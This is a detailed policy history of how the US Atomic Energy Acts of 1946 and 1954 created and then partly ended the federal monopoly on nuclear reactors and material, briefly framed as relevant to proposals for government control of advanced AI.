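# The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the end of the federal atomic monopoly

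## The federal monopoly created in 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first allowed private companies in the United States to build and own nuclear power reactors, under license. Until then, the federal government had owned the country's large reactors, the plants that made bomb material and reactor fuel, and the material itself. After the Act, it still owned all nuclear weapons and all fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium used in both reactors and bombs. The Act partly opened a technology that the government had monopolized for security reasons, so it is relevant to proposals to put the most capable artificial intelligence under one government-controlled project and license private developers later.

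The monopoly dates from August 1, 1946, when President Harry Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The AEC was a civilian agency of five full-time members, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. It ran the atomic program from January 1947, also licensed private users after 1954, and closed in 1975. The Joint Committee, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, wrote atomic legislation for both houses and oversaw the AEC. It lasted until 1977.

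### One material for reactors and bombs

A reactor releases heat from atomic nuclei at a steady rate. When the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium 235 absorbs a neutron, it can split. This splitting, called fission, releases a large amount of energy and two or more neutrons. If on average one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, puts the heat from one pound of fully fissioned uranium 235 at about ten million kilowatt-hours.

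In a nuclear power station, the fuel sits in rods inside a vessel, and a coolant flows past the rods and carries off the heat. The heat makes steam, which drives a turbine, much as in a coal plant. Neutrons leave a fission too fast to split the next nucleus efficiently, so most designs place a moderator such as water or graphite between the rods to slow them down. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, slide in to stop the reaction and out to restart it. A bomb uses the same chain reaction without controls. Its mechanism brings together enough concentrated material for the reaction to multiply in about a millionth of a second, before the material blows itself apart.

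Few isotopes (forms of an element that differ in atomic weight) can fuel either device. Uranium 235 is the only one found in nature in useful amounts, and it makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium 238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Engineers in the 1940s had two solutions to this problem.

The first was enrichment, which raises the share of uranium 235. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operators pumped gaseous uranium against thin porous barriers. The lighter molecules, which carried uranium 235, passed through slightly more often than the heavier ones, and over hundreds of stages the share of uranium 235 rose substantially. A typical power reactor needs uranium with a few percent of uranium 235, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. The method is the same for both, so an enrichment plant built for reactor fuel is a long step toward one for weapons.

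The second way used a reactor. Uranium 238 in the fuel captures spare neutrons and turns into plutonium 239. Chemists can separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and it works in both reactors and bombs. The government built the reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. A civilian power reactor with uranium 238 in its fuel also makes it, whether or not the owner has a use for it.

Controlling the material therefore meant controlling the technology. An enriched-uranium reactor could not start without fuel from a government plant. A reactor running on natural uranium could, but it would produce plutonium, all of which belonged to the government. Washington knew of the connection between atomic power and weapons before the war ended. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* recounts that the Uranium Committee's first report to President Roosevelt, in November 1939, named both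 atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities.

Congress called enriched uranium and plutonium "fissionable material" in 1946 and renamed them "special nuclear material" in 1954. Source material means uranium, thorium and their ores before enrichment. Under the 1954 Act, a production facility is equipment that can make significant quantities of special nuclear material, such as an enrichment plant, and a utilization facility is equipment that uses the material, in practice a reactor. The 1946 Act had a single broad class of "facilities for the production of fissionable material".

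### What the 1946 Act reserved to the government

Section 5 gave the AEC title to all fissionable material in the United States, including any produced in future, and promised compensation to those who lost property as a result. A university or hospital could hold fissionable material with the AEC's permission, but could not own it. The AEC could distribute it for research, for medical therapy and to licensees, always in amounts too small for a weapon, and had to take it back from anyone who ignored the safety standards or used it for an undisclosed purpose. Private persons could not import or export fissionable material, or take part directly or indirectly in making it abroad. Congress regulated source material less strictly. Private miners could still dig and sell uranium ore, but they needed an AEC license to transfer it once it had left the ground, and the AEC could requisition what it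 needed.

Under section 4, the AEC was also the "exclusive owner" of the facilities that produced fissionable material. Congress exempted only research equipment that the AEC believed could not produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Outside research, manufacturers of such equipment, or of important parts designed for it, needed a license. Producing weapons required the President's express consent at least once a year, and the President also set the amount of fissionable material the AEC's plants would produce annually. A willful violation of the rules on material, production or weapons carried up to five years in prison, or death if the offender intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended it.

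Section 11 barred patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for using it in a weapon, and revoked existing ones, again with compensation. If an invention had other uses, its patent remained valid for those uses only. Inventors who had not applied for a patent had to report such inventions to the AEC, generally within 60 days, and could apply for an award. Civilian reactor inventions stayed patentable, but the AEC had to declare a patent "affected with the public interest" where the purposes of the Act required it. Any licensee could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, an arrangement known as compulsory patent licensing.

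The two houses disagreed over these terms. The blog Atomic Insights, in *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, recounts that Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado spoke for 90 minutes in the conference committee in favor of the stricter Senate text. Patents are published descriptions, and the blog quotes Byron Miller, who helped write the law, as saying Millikin's reason was that only the Senate's patent section would preserve the secrecy that other parts of the bill demanded.

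Section 10 of the act imposed the secrecy. Restricted data, the new class of secret information, covered power production as well as weapons, so an engineer could not lawfully learn the secret parts of power-reactor design without official clearance. Contractors and licensees could not give anyone access to restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated that person's character, associations and loyalty and the AEC had approved. Other nations, including the wartime allies Britain and Canada, could not receive information on industrial uses until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed.

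Section 7 set out how civilian use might begin. Once the AEC judged some nonmilitary use to be "of practical value", it had to send the President a report giving the facts, its estimate of the social, political, economic and international effects, and its advice on new legislation. The President then passed the report to Congress. After Congress had been in session for a further 90 days, the AEC could issue licenses unless a new law forbade it. Licenses were nonexclusive, ran for a fixed term, and could be revoked at any time. The AEC also had to refuse a license, or attach conditions to it, if the licensee's activities might foster a monopoly. The 1954 Act kept the test of practical value as a condition for commercial licenses.

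This procedure would have done very little for an electric utility that wanted its own reactor. Section 7(a) ruled out a license for any activity that produced fissionable material in the process, except as sections 3 and 4 allowed, and section 4 reserved production on any significant scale to the AEC. The U.S. Congress had defined production facilities as any equipment "capable of such production", with no minimum quantity, and left the AEC to decide which equipment qualified. An ordinary power reactor makes plutonium, which is fissionable, so the ban on private production would have blocked a private power station of useful size even after a favorable report and 90 days without action by Congress. The AEC could sell utilities surplus energy from its own production plants, but private ownership of power reactors needed a new statute.

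### Why Congress chose a monopoly

In a letter to Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, the bill's sponsor, Truman wrote that "the disadvantages of Government monopoly are small" compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or produce fissionable material (Truman Library, 1946). The worry was that material in many private hands might be diverted into a weapon, while a single government owner could account for all of it.

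That is a good argument for public ownership of plutonium and enriched uranium, but a weaker one for public ownership of every reactor, and Truman did not use it for that purpose. In the same letter he wanted devices that used atomic energy to be "fully available for private development", with compulsory licensing of the patents. Congress enacted something close to this division between public material and private machines eight years later. The 1946 Act was stricter because a power reactor also produces plutonium.

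Most of the fighting in 1945 and 1946 was over which part of the government should hold the monopoly. The War Department had begun planning in 1944, and its work led to the May-Johnson bill of October 1945. According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on the website The President and the Bomb, Congress and eventually Truman rejected that bill because it gave the military too much power. Atomic scientists led the opposition. McMahon's rival bill put civilians in charge. The final text kept his civilian commission but added a Military Liaison Committee, which could take disagreements with the AEC to the Secretaries of War and the Navy and, if either of them agreed, to the President. Mazuzan and Walker note the irony that some of the most conservative members of Congress, lifelong opponents of big government, championed the government monopoly.

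Secrecy had wide support, though some of the reasons for it were weaker than others. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and a section the drafters had titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". TIME reported in *The Congress* that the senators on McMahon's committee all wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, even though scientists insisted there was no secret to guard. The Soviet test of 1949 suggests that the scientists were closer to the truth, at least about how long such a secret could last.

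There was also hope for an international agreement, but it soon failed. In March 1946 the U.S. Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) separated "safe" from "dangerous" activities and set out the functions of a proposed international Atomic Development Authority. David Lilienthal, later the first chairman of the AEC, was one of its main authors. The plan Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations that June grew out of this report. Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, finds that the report also influenced the domestic law, which likewise combined development, production and control in a single agency.

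The Soviet Union did not accept the plan. The 1946 Act nevertheless contained provisions that made sense mainly if it had. An international agreement would override any conflicting part of the Act, and the United States would share industrial information with other countries once safeguards were in place. Congress acknowledged in the Act's opening declaration that nobody could yet determine the civilian effects of atomic energy and that any legislation would need revision from time to time.

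### Government plants, company operators

For all this, the government did not run its own plants. The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime bomb program, had hired companies and universities to operate them, and the AEC inherited the arrangement at midnight on December 31, 1946. According to Lilienthal, Bacher and colleagues (1947), in *Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the Army's organization then had more than 5,000 direct employees, military and civilian, while its contractors had more than 50,000 people at work in the installations. The main operators were these:

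| Site | Work | Operator in January 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge gaseous-diffusion plant, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | Carbide & Carbon Chemicals, a Union Carbide company |
| Clinton Laboratories, Oak Ridge | General nuclear research | Monsanto Chemical |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | General Electric |
| Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, New York (under construction) | Research on power from atomic energy | General Electric |
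| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Weapons research | University of California |
| Argonne National Laboratory, Illinois | Nuclear research | University of Chicago |

The 1946 Act did not require the AEC to keep this system. It allowed production contracts if the contractor accepted frequent inspections, followed the AEC's safety and security rules, and got permission before subcontracting any work. Mazuzan and Walker judge that the five commissioners had no workable alternative, since hiring the scientists, engineers and technicians directly would have caused long delays, and none of them much wanted to do it. Buck points out that the government had previously used such contracts only in national emergencies. They now became the normal peacetime method, and the AEC relied on them again for its three-year, $3 billion expansion in the early 1950s. Du Pont, which had run Hanford during the war, returned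 to operate the new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, and contractors also ran the new enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio.

Under the federal monopoly, the AEC owned the reactors, the separation plants and all the plutonium, and it decided who could see what. But company employees had much of the working knowledge, such as how to keep a diffusion cascade running or handle irradiated fuel. Some of this knowledge concerned civilian power. In 1946 engineers from Westinghouse, Allis-Chalmers and General Electric went to Oak Ridge to work on the Daniels pile, a planned power reactor, and learned the basics there before the AEC canceled the project in 1947.

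This knowledge was spread very unevenly. A cleared General Electric engineer at Hanford might know a production reactor in detail, while the head of an electric company, who would later have to decide whether to buy a power reactor, could not see the secret technical data without the AEC's permission. The contractors also could not use what they knew to build businesses of their own. By the time Congress revised the law in 1954, General Electric had operated Hanford for about eight years but owned neither the reactors nor the plutonium they produced.

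## Why the government gave up part of its monopoly, 1950 to early 1954

In the summer of 1950, Charles Thomas of Monsanto Chemical, an AEC contractor that had run the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, proposed that his company design, build, own and operate dual-purpose reactors at its expense. The AEC would buy their plutonium for weapons, and the company would sell their electricity. Mazuzan and Walker explain that the plan suited both sides because the AEC badly needed plutonium, while Monsanto would see secret reactor data and use its plutonium sales to offset the high cost of atomic electricity.

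Some AEC officials had wanted companies to take part for years. As chairman, Lilienthal let two committees of executives examine secret reactor work. One was headed by James Parker of Detroit Edison and the other by Philip Sporn of American Gas and Service Corporation, who had repeatedly pleaded with Lilienthal for information. After leaving office, Lilienthal called for repeal of the 1946 Act. He wrote in Collier's magazine in June 1950 that "no Soviet industrial monopoly is more completely owned by the state" than atomic energy was in America.

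### What the study groups concluded

That fall, Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison made an offer similar to Monsanto's, and in January 1951 the AEC announced an Industrial Participation Program. Under agreements described in Physics Today that August, each group would survey the AEC's reactor work and judge whether it could design, build and run a reactor, and whether doing so made economic sense. The AEC gave security clearances to some of the companies' technical staff. The companies paid for the studies themselves, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Nuclear Power Reactor Technology, 1950-1953 (Part 1)*, though the AEC said it would consider financing development of a promising design.

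Four pairs of companies took part in the first round:

| Group | Main designs studied |
|---|---|
| Monsanto Chemical and Union Electric | Graphite moderator, liquid sodium coolant, natural uranium fuel |
| Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison | Fast breeder cooled by liquid metal |
| Commonwealth Edison and Public Service Company of Northern Illinois | Natural uranium fuel, with either graphite and helium or heavy water |
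| Pacific Gas and Electric and Bechtel | Heavy-water moderator with ordinary water as coolant; sodium-cooled breeder |

Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. A breeder reactor uses its spare neutrons to turn uranium 238 into plutonium, making more fissile material than it consumes.

In May 1953 the AEC published declassified versions of the four reports, which Physics Today's *Industrial Atomic Power* summarized that July. All four groups thought dual-purpose reactors were technically feasible and expected plutonium sales to reduce the cost of the electricity. They also agreed that no reactor built in the very near future could cover its costs by selling electricity alone.

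Monsanto and Union Electric called plutonium production their "prime criterion of operation", according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Nuclear Power Reactor Technology, 1950-1953 (Part II)* (2016). Their reactor would have run at full power even when nobody needed the electricity, with the unused steam bypassing the turbines. They planned for a switch to power production alone after five years, and left room to replace the reactor with fossil-fired boilers once the AEC stopped buying plutonium. The proposal was closer to a contract to supply plutonium for weapons, with electricity as a secondary product, than to a new way of competing with coal.

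Dow and Detroit Edison believed atomic power had a commercial future only if engineers could develop breeder reactors, whose surplus fuel might offset their high construction cost. In June 1953 AEC chairman Gordon Dean announced that an experimental breeder in Idaho had made plutonium at least as fast as it used up uranium 235. The result confirmed that breeding was physically possible, but utilities could not use it to determine what a full-size plant would cost.

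Some industry spokesmen had doubts about the plutonium trade because the government was the only possible buyer and the military would eventually have enough. Any purchases after that would only subsidize the owners of the power plants. One suggested remedy was a "close-out" payment, a sum fixed in advance that the government would owe a company for canceling the contract.

### The AEC's policy statement and the hearings of 1953

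On May 26, 1953, the Joint Committee released a policy statement on nuclear power that the AEC had submitted with a draft bill. The AEC called competitive nuclear power a goal of national importance. It asked Congress for interim legislation to let private groups own reactors, lease or buy fissile material, and use or transfer any material that the AEC did not buy from them. It also offered to do relevant research in its laboratories, grant more liberal patent rights, and gradually release reactor information.

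The AEC also concluded that it was too early for the report on practical value that section 7 of the 1946 Act required. It was therefore asking Congress to admit private owners before it could certify that civilian reactors were of practical value. It also wanted power plants that did not depend on government plutonium purchases, although all four study groups had found that no early reactor could pay without those purchases.

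Mazuzan and Walker describe the statement as a compromise between the AEC's staff, whose early drafts had the government developing atomic power with private help, and President Dwight Eisenhower's advisers, who wanted private companies to develop it with government help. Dean's version called for both the government and private companies to take part but did not specify how they would split the cost.

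Representative Chet Holifield of California, a member of the Joint Committee, attacked the plan as a "giveaway" and argued that it would mainly benefit companies that already held AEC contracts. Dean answered that the AEC would not give away or even sell any of its facilities, and that companies would own only what they had built or bought. His answer was fair about buildings and materials, but it did not address the knowledge that contractors had gained at public expense, which would be their real advantage over newcomers.

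The Joint Committee had already begun its own inquiry. By the fall of 1952 its staff had compiled a 400-page collection of papers, *Atomic Power and Private Enterprise*, with an informal poll that found strong interest in opening the technology. In June 1953 the committee began a month of public hearings, at which more than 50 people spoke for 46 companies, organizations and government agencies. Nearly all the witnesses thought atomic power was important to the economy, and most said it would need government assistance, including help with research and investment. The hearings made clear that companies would not bear the full cost of development.

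### Weapons, foreign rivals and the budget

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 at first delayed civilian power. The AEC had approved Sporn's committee that same month, but weapons soon took priority over it, especially after Truman decided in January 1950 to proceed with the hydrogen bomb. Atomic construction accounted for 3 percent of all building expenditure in the United States over the six months covered by the AEC's *Eleventh Semiannual Report*. American Heritage suggests that officials also held power reactors back because they would burn material that could go into bombs, though it says the evidence is scarce.

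By 1954 the country had enough uranium for its military needs, according to Buck, so a civilian reactor no longer had to compete with the bomb program for fuel. The military program had also produced a usable reactor design. Captain Hyman Rickover's naval group and Westinghouse had built a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor, which started up in March 1953 and generated power in May.

Meanwhile, officials had begun to warn that other countries might take the lead in civilian reactors. The United States did not urgently need nuclear electricity. A presidential commission under William Paley had reported in 1952 that world shortages of fossil fuel might become serious as early as 1975, which left about a generation to prepare. Other countries needed new sources of power sooner, and AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned in October 1953 that they might gravitate toward the Soviet Union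 if it won what he called the "nuclear power race". Holifield said the United States would "not take second place in the contest".

Britain was a friendlier rival, but its progress also worried American officials. In 1953 the British began building Calder Hall, a station meant to produce both plutonium and electricity. American companies had studied dual-purpose reactors for two years without building any. Davis (2013), in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, notes that such reactors later spread in Britain and the Soviet Union, while the United States built only one, at Hanford.

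Eisenhower also wanted to limit government spending. INL's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the federal reactor laboratory in Idaho, reports that annual defense spending rose from $13.5 billion to $50 billion during Truman's last three years. In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council decided against a reactor for large ships. The AEC then chose to build an early demonstration power plant instead, according to a government progress report, *Part IV - Reactor Development*. The saving was limited, because the government had to pay for the reactor at that plant, in Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

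Eisenhower wanted to limit the federal role in electricity both to save money and on principle. His budget requested no new generating plants for the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company. When a reporter asked about the Authority at a press conference in February 1954, Eisenhower said that a whole region's claim that it could not expand without the federal government was "just what frightens me" (Eisenhower, 1954, *The President's News Conference*). He was talking about coal-fired electricity, but the same objection would have applied to a federal monopoly of atomic power.

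### The Atoms for Peace speech

Eisenhower's speech "Atomic Power for Peace", the most famous statement of the new policy, began as a warning about nuclear war. He had grown more worried about the arms race after taking office, and when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, he became more determined to explain the danger to the public. His advisers worked on the speech for months, but he found their drafts too negative because they dwelt on destruction, so he decided to combine the warning with a hopeful proposal. He delivered the speech to the United Nations General Assembly on December 8, 1953.

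Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute fissile material to a new International Atomic Energy Agency, which would allocate it for peaceful uses. This was much more modest than the Baruch plan of 1946, because the nuclear powers could keep their weapons and plants and would give up only the material they chose to contribute.

Mazuzan and Walker consider the speech partly propaganda but also a sincere attempt to put atomic energy to constructive use. Eisenhower privately acknowledged that the plan would favor the United States. The Soviet Union had a smaller stockpile of bomb material, so equal contributions would have taken a larger share of it. The Soviet Union did not agree to the pool, which was never created in that form. Eisenhower kept using the name Atoms for Peace to promote nuclear commerce.

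The speech offered nothing directly to an American company that wanted to own a reactor, but it made a new law necessary because the 1946 Act prohibited the government from transferring fissile material to other countries. The Atomic Energy Commission also wanted to lift this ban for a less idealistic reason. Its *Statement on Proposed Changes in the Atomic Energy Act* argued that the power to supply such material would give the United States leverage in negotiations with foreign governments, particularly over buying uranium.

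### The message to Congress of February 17, 1954

Ten weeks after the speech, Eisenhower asked Congress to amend the 1946 Act. Davis lists his five recommendations for the domestic industry:

1. Relax the restrictions on owning or leasing fissionable material and the facilities that could produce it.
2. Permit companies to make, own and operate reactors under AEC licenses.
3. Authorize the AEC to set minimum safety and security rules for the use and possession of fissionable material.
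4. Let the AEC supply licensees with special materials and services at prices that would compensate the government for their value and its expenses.
5. Allow more private patents, including on methods of producing fissionable material, while requiring owners of essential patents to license them to others for a limited period.

The patent proposal addressed part of Holifield's complaint. Eisenhower recognized that companies with access to the government program might use patents to keep others out, and he wanted compulsory licensing to last at least five years while more companies entered the field. He also said the new industry should develop "self-reliance and self-sufficiency", though he assumed in the fourth recommendation that it would begin with help from the AEC.

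Eisenhower's requests concerning other countries were mainly about defense. He wanted to give allied commanders in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) the tactical information they needed to plan for a war in Europe. The N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Atom Laws* reported that this would cover the use and effects of atomic weapons but not how to make them. He also asked for authority to share restricted data and atomic research with friendly nations.

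On the day Eisenhower sent the message, a reporter asked him how urgently Congress needed to act. He did not mention private power. He recalled that, as a military commander, he had "very seriously suffered" because the law's secrecy rules kept him from discussing weapons and tactics with allies. Eisenhower (1954), *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, issued that August, also begins with military information for allies. A spoken answer and an opening paragraph are thin evidence of a President's priorities, but both suggest that he did not personally consider private reactors the most pressing issue.

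### Weighing the causes

The move toward private reactors began before the Soviet thermonuclear test and the United Nations speech. The AEC opened its reactor data to companies in 1951, and its staff had drafted legislation by May 1953. It sent a revised bill to the Bureau of the Budget in November, a month before the speech. Both events probably helped the legislation through Congress, since a bill to promote peaceful atomic power and strengthen the country's allies was easier to defend than a bill to help electric utilities and equipment makers.

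Cold War prestige explains why the government hurried better than it explains why it allowed private ownership. The government could have tried to beat the Soviet Union to a working power station by building one itself, and Shippingport was such a project. Holifield feared Soviet competition as much as anyone in Congress, but he still opposed the AEC's plan.

Belief in private enterprise accounts for the form of the change. Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, already wanted to end the monopoly in 1950, well before the Republicans took office. Time reported that in 1954 the AEC's five commissioners, three of them Truman appointees, told Congress that "complete Government dominance" of the field could change American society as much as nuclear power itself. But this belief could not have produced the change by itself, because it had been just as strong in 1946, when conservative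 members of Congress championed the monopoly. By 1954 the Soviet Union had its own bombs, the American military had enough uranium, and a reactor suitable for power was running, so Congress could follow its usual preference for private industry with less apparent risk.

Commercial demand is harder to judge, because companies wanted some parts of the business much more than others. They were eager to study it. In August 1951 the AEC had to postpone further proposals because its technical staff and laboratories were already too busy (Physics Today, 1951). By early 1954 it had approved twelve study groups. In 1952 it accepted an offer from Dow and Detroit Edison of a further $250,000 program of studies and development work (Physics Today, *Industrial Atomic Power*, 1952). For a large company this was a cheap way to learn a secret technology and stay involved in case it became profitable.

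Companies were less enthusiastic when they had to risk large sums. In May 1953 North American Aviation, which had learned reactor engineering under an AEC contract, announced that it was ready to build a $10 million pilot plant. Its chairman, J. H. Kindelberger, said the company did not intend to sell electricity. It wanted to sell reactors but still needed a buyer, and he described it as "in the market for customers". He was willing to work with industry alone or with industry and the government together.

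Industry wanted information and the right to own reactors, while the government wanted industry to help pay for them. The companies that pushed hardest were mostly AEC contractors and a few large utilities, and they had the most to gain from establishing themselves early. Their interest was genuine, but it gave Congress little reason to expect private owners to build power reactors without public money.

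## The Joint Committee: writing the law and supervising the result

In February 1954 the AEC sent the Joint Committee two draft bills, one on private participation in atomic energy and the other on security and foreign cooperation. The committee's chairman, Representative Sterling Cole, a New York Republican, refused to introduce them. Mazuzan and Walker quote his complaint to the House that the drafts gave the President "complete, unlimited, and unrestricted authority" at home and abroad. Cole did not think his own committee would accept them, let alone the whole House.

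The committee wrote its own bill instead. Corbin Allardice, its staff director, wanted one measure in place of the AEC's two. He drafted it with Cole; the vice chairman, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa; and the committee's counsel, George Norris Jr., who knew industry well. Norris took the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Federal Communications Act of 1934, under which the government licenses radio stations. The model was attractive because a broadcaster owns its station but only borrows the frequency, and the bill treated reactor owners and their fissile material in much the same way. The parallel was weaker on safety, because a badly run reactor, unlike a radio station, can injure its neighbors.

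The full committee then reviewed the draft line by line for about five weeks and had a bill ready in April. Time described the bill's two main aims as creating a private atomic-power industry and preparing allies for both atomic warfare and peaceful uses of atomic energy.

### What the hearings changed

The committee held closed and public hearings from May 3 to June 18. It called the first closed session to hear the commissioners' views on the bill, but the meeting turned into a quarrel about Lewis Strauss, the financier who had become AEC chairman in July 1953. The draft made the chairman the "principal officer" of the agency. Strauss was also Eisenhower's special adviser on atomic energy, so he already had information that his colleagues lacked. Commissioner Thomas Murray, an engineer and manufacturer whom Truman had appointed, told the committee that the phrase could lead to "a de facto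 one-man commission". Two other commissioners, Henry Smyth and Eugene Zuckert, had similar but milder doubts.

The committee gave way, and the final law, the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954), made the chairman only the "official spokesman" and gave each commissioner equal responsibility and authority and one vote. Murray had also wanted a guarantee that every commissioner could see all the agency's information, but Section 21, which sets out the commissioners' powers, did not include one.

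The committee insisted on keeping fissile material in public ownership. The AEC argued that the government could not practically keep title to the fuel if private companies were going to own the reactors, and most industry witnesses agreed. But committee members believed that Congress would never pass a bill that let private owners hold enough material to make weapons. The committee did yield on patents, adding five years of compulsory licensing at the request of Strauss and the President.

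Company executives wanted the bill but disliked parts of it. Alfred Iddles, president of the equipment maker Babcock and Wilcox, warned that the licensing rules and government ownership of the fuel would discourage investors. Francis McCune of General Electric expected atomic energy to be "one of the most heavily regulated of all American industries" and could accept that if the Act made the rules clear.

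Congress wrote that the AEC should protect "the health and safety of the public" and left the agency to decide what this required. Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion in the legislative history of what the dangers were. The committee members reasonably thought detailed rules would be unwise in a field that was changing so fast, but this meant the AEC would settle many of the important questions by regulation after the Act passed. Congress would then have to rely on the Joint Committee to follow what the agency was doing.

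### Public power, private power and Dixon-Yates

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sent the Senate its explanation of the revised bill on June 30, in *Amending Atomic energy act of 1946, as amended, and for other purposes* (1954). Committee members Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, both Democratic representatives, filed a dissent.

Most of the leading figures in that summer's fight sat on the committee. The letterhead of Cole's January letter to Eisenhower lists all eighteen members (Cole 1954). They included William Knowland of California, the Republican leader in the Senate, and two Democrats, Clinton Anderson of New Mexico and Edwin Johnson of Colorado, who would offer the main amendments against the bill's treatment of electricity. Johnson had also been a sponsor of the May-Johnson bill.

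They were continuing an argument much older than atomic energy. Private companies sold most of the electricity in the United States, but the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), other federal agencies, city governments and rural cooperatives also supplied it. Supporters of public power had long since won laws giving public bodies and cooperatives first claim on electricity from federal dams. They now feared the kind of giveaway that Holifield had attacked in 1953, and they feared that the government would not be able to build its own atomic power stations. The private companies feared an atomic version of the TVA.

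A contract for a coal-fired power station made the argument much worse. The AEC's enrichment plants used enormous amounts of electricity, and the TVA supplied part of it. The TVA wanted to build a new steam plant to meet growing demand around Memphis, but Eisenhower had left it out of his budget. His officials turned instead to two utility executives, Edgar Dixon of Middle South Utilities and Eugene Yates of the Southern Company. Their companies would build a power station at West Memphis, Arkansas, under a long-term contract with the AEC. Its electricity would go to the TVA to replace the power the TVA was sending to the AEC's enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky.

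The AEC would have paid for electricity it would never use so that the TVA would not have to build a power station. Three of the five commissioners objected to giving the agency this role, but in June Eisenhower told the AEC to proceed.

The Dixon-Yates contract had nothing to do with reactors, but it became part of the debate because the AEC's authority to buy electricity came from the atomic energy laws, which the Senate was about to rewrite. The bill's opponents had warned that the administration would use the AEC to help private utilities, and they could now cite the contract as evidence that it was already doing so.

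### The Senate debate and the votes

The Senate took up the bill in the middle of July, and the opponents, mostly Democrats from the South and West, talked for about two weeks. Knowland eventually kept the chamber in session around the clock. The Congressional Record (1954) for July 21 gives the "legislative day" as July 2, because the Senate had been recessing instead of adjourning. Senate rules let a senator speak only twice on the same question in one legislative day, but every amendment raised a new question, so the limit did little to shorten the debate.

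Anderson's amendment came to a vote that day. It would have let the AEC buy electricity only from suppliers that delivered directly to its installations, and sent every new power contract to the Joint Committee. The first part would have stopped Dixon-Yates, since the West Memphis plant was to supply the TVA. The Senate rejected the amendment by 55 votes to 36, according to *83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 189* in Voteview's database of congressional votes. The Senate then adopted language that allowed the AEC to sign this kind of replacement contract.

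The public-power senators did better the next day. Johnson proposed letting the AEC generate electricity from atomic energy and sell it commercially, and the Senate narrowly agreed. If the amendment had become law, the AEC could have built power stations that competed with the companies it licensed. Private utilities had hoped the bill would rule this out.

Knowland tried to cut off debate on July 26, but he needed the votes of two thirds of the whole Senate and got fewer than half. The House passed its version the same day, without Johnson's amendment, and the Senate passed its own on July 27.

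A conference committee of members from both houses then had to reconcile the two texts. The Joint Committee was meant to prevent this problem by sending the same bill to each house, but floor amendments had made the versions differ. The conferees removed Johnson's amendment. They also gave the House much of what it wanted on patents, and this concession helped turn the Senate against their report. The Senate rejected the report 48 to 41 on August 13, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 242*.

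Conference reports are rarely rejected, and this rejection gave the Senate's side more bargaining power. The conferees met again and restored the five years of compulsory patent licensing. Cole filed their second report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954), on August 16, and both houses accepted it. In *Budget Bureau Reviews the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Jones (1954) recommended on August 24 that the President approve the bill. Eisenhower signed it six days later, and in his statement he was still answering what he regarded as misunderstandings about public and private atomic power.

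### The bargain in section 44

Section 44 of the Act, a single paragraph, contains the settlement on electricity. If the AEC's production plants or experimental reactors generated energy, the agency could use it, transfer it to other government agencies, or sell it to utilities and other users at reasonable prices. When selling it, the AEC had to give preference to public bodies, cooperatives, and private utilities serving high-cost areas that had no public or cooperative supplier.

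The last sentence gave private companies what they most wanted by barring the AEC from selling energy commercially unless it came from running the agency's research and development facilities or its production plants. The AEC could build a reactor to test a design and sell the electricity, but it could not build one just to supply a region with power. Johnson had wanted the law to allow that.

Public-power supporters thus won a preference for electricity that the AEC would rarely have in large amounts, while private companies were free of their most dangerous potential competitor. The bargain looks one-sided, but it did not shut out public power entirely. City utilities, cooperatives and the TVA could apply for reactor licenses on the same footing as companies. The Act's definition of a "person" who may hold a license covers every government agency except the AEC.

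The exceptions were also open to dispute. Nobody had said how large an experimental reactor could be, and a large enough one would in effect be a power station. In 1956 supporters of public power tried to take advantage of this with the Gore-Holifield bill, which would have had the AEC build large demonstration reactors, but Congress did not pass it. The exception for production plants became important later, at Hanford.

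### The committee's powers after 1954

Chapter 17 of the Act continued the Joint Committee in a stronger form. No party could have more than five of the nine members from either house, so a party with a large majority in Congress still could not fill the committee with its own members. The chairmanship would alternate between the houses with each new Congress. According to the committee's own account of its work (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974), only senators had held the post before Cole's election in 1953.

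The Joint Committee's main source of power was information. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed" about all its activities, as the 1946 Act had already required. The agency therefore had to volunteer what it was doing without waiting to be asked. The 1954 Act put a similar duty on the Defense Department for atomic matters, and any other agency had to supply what the committee requested. The committee was to hold hearings on the state of the atomic industry in the first 60 days of each session.

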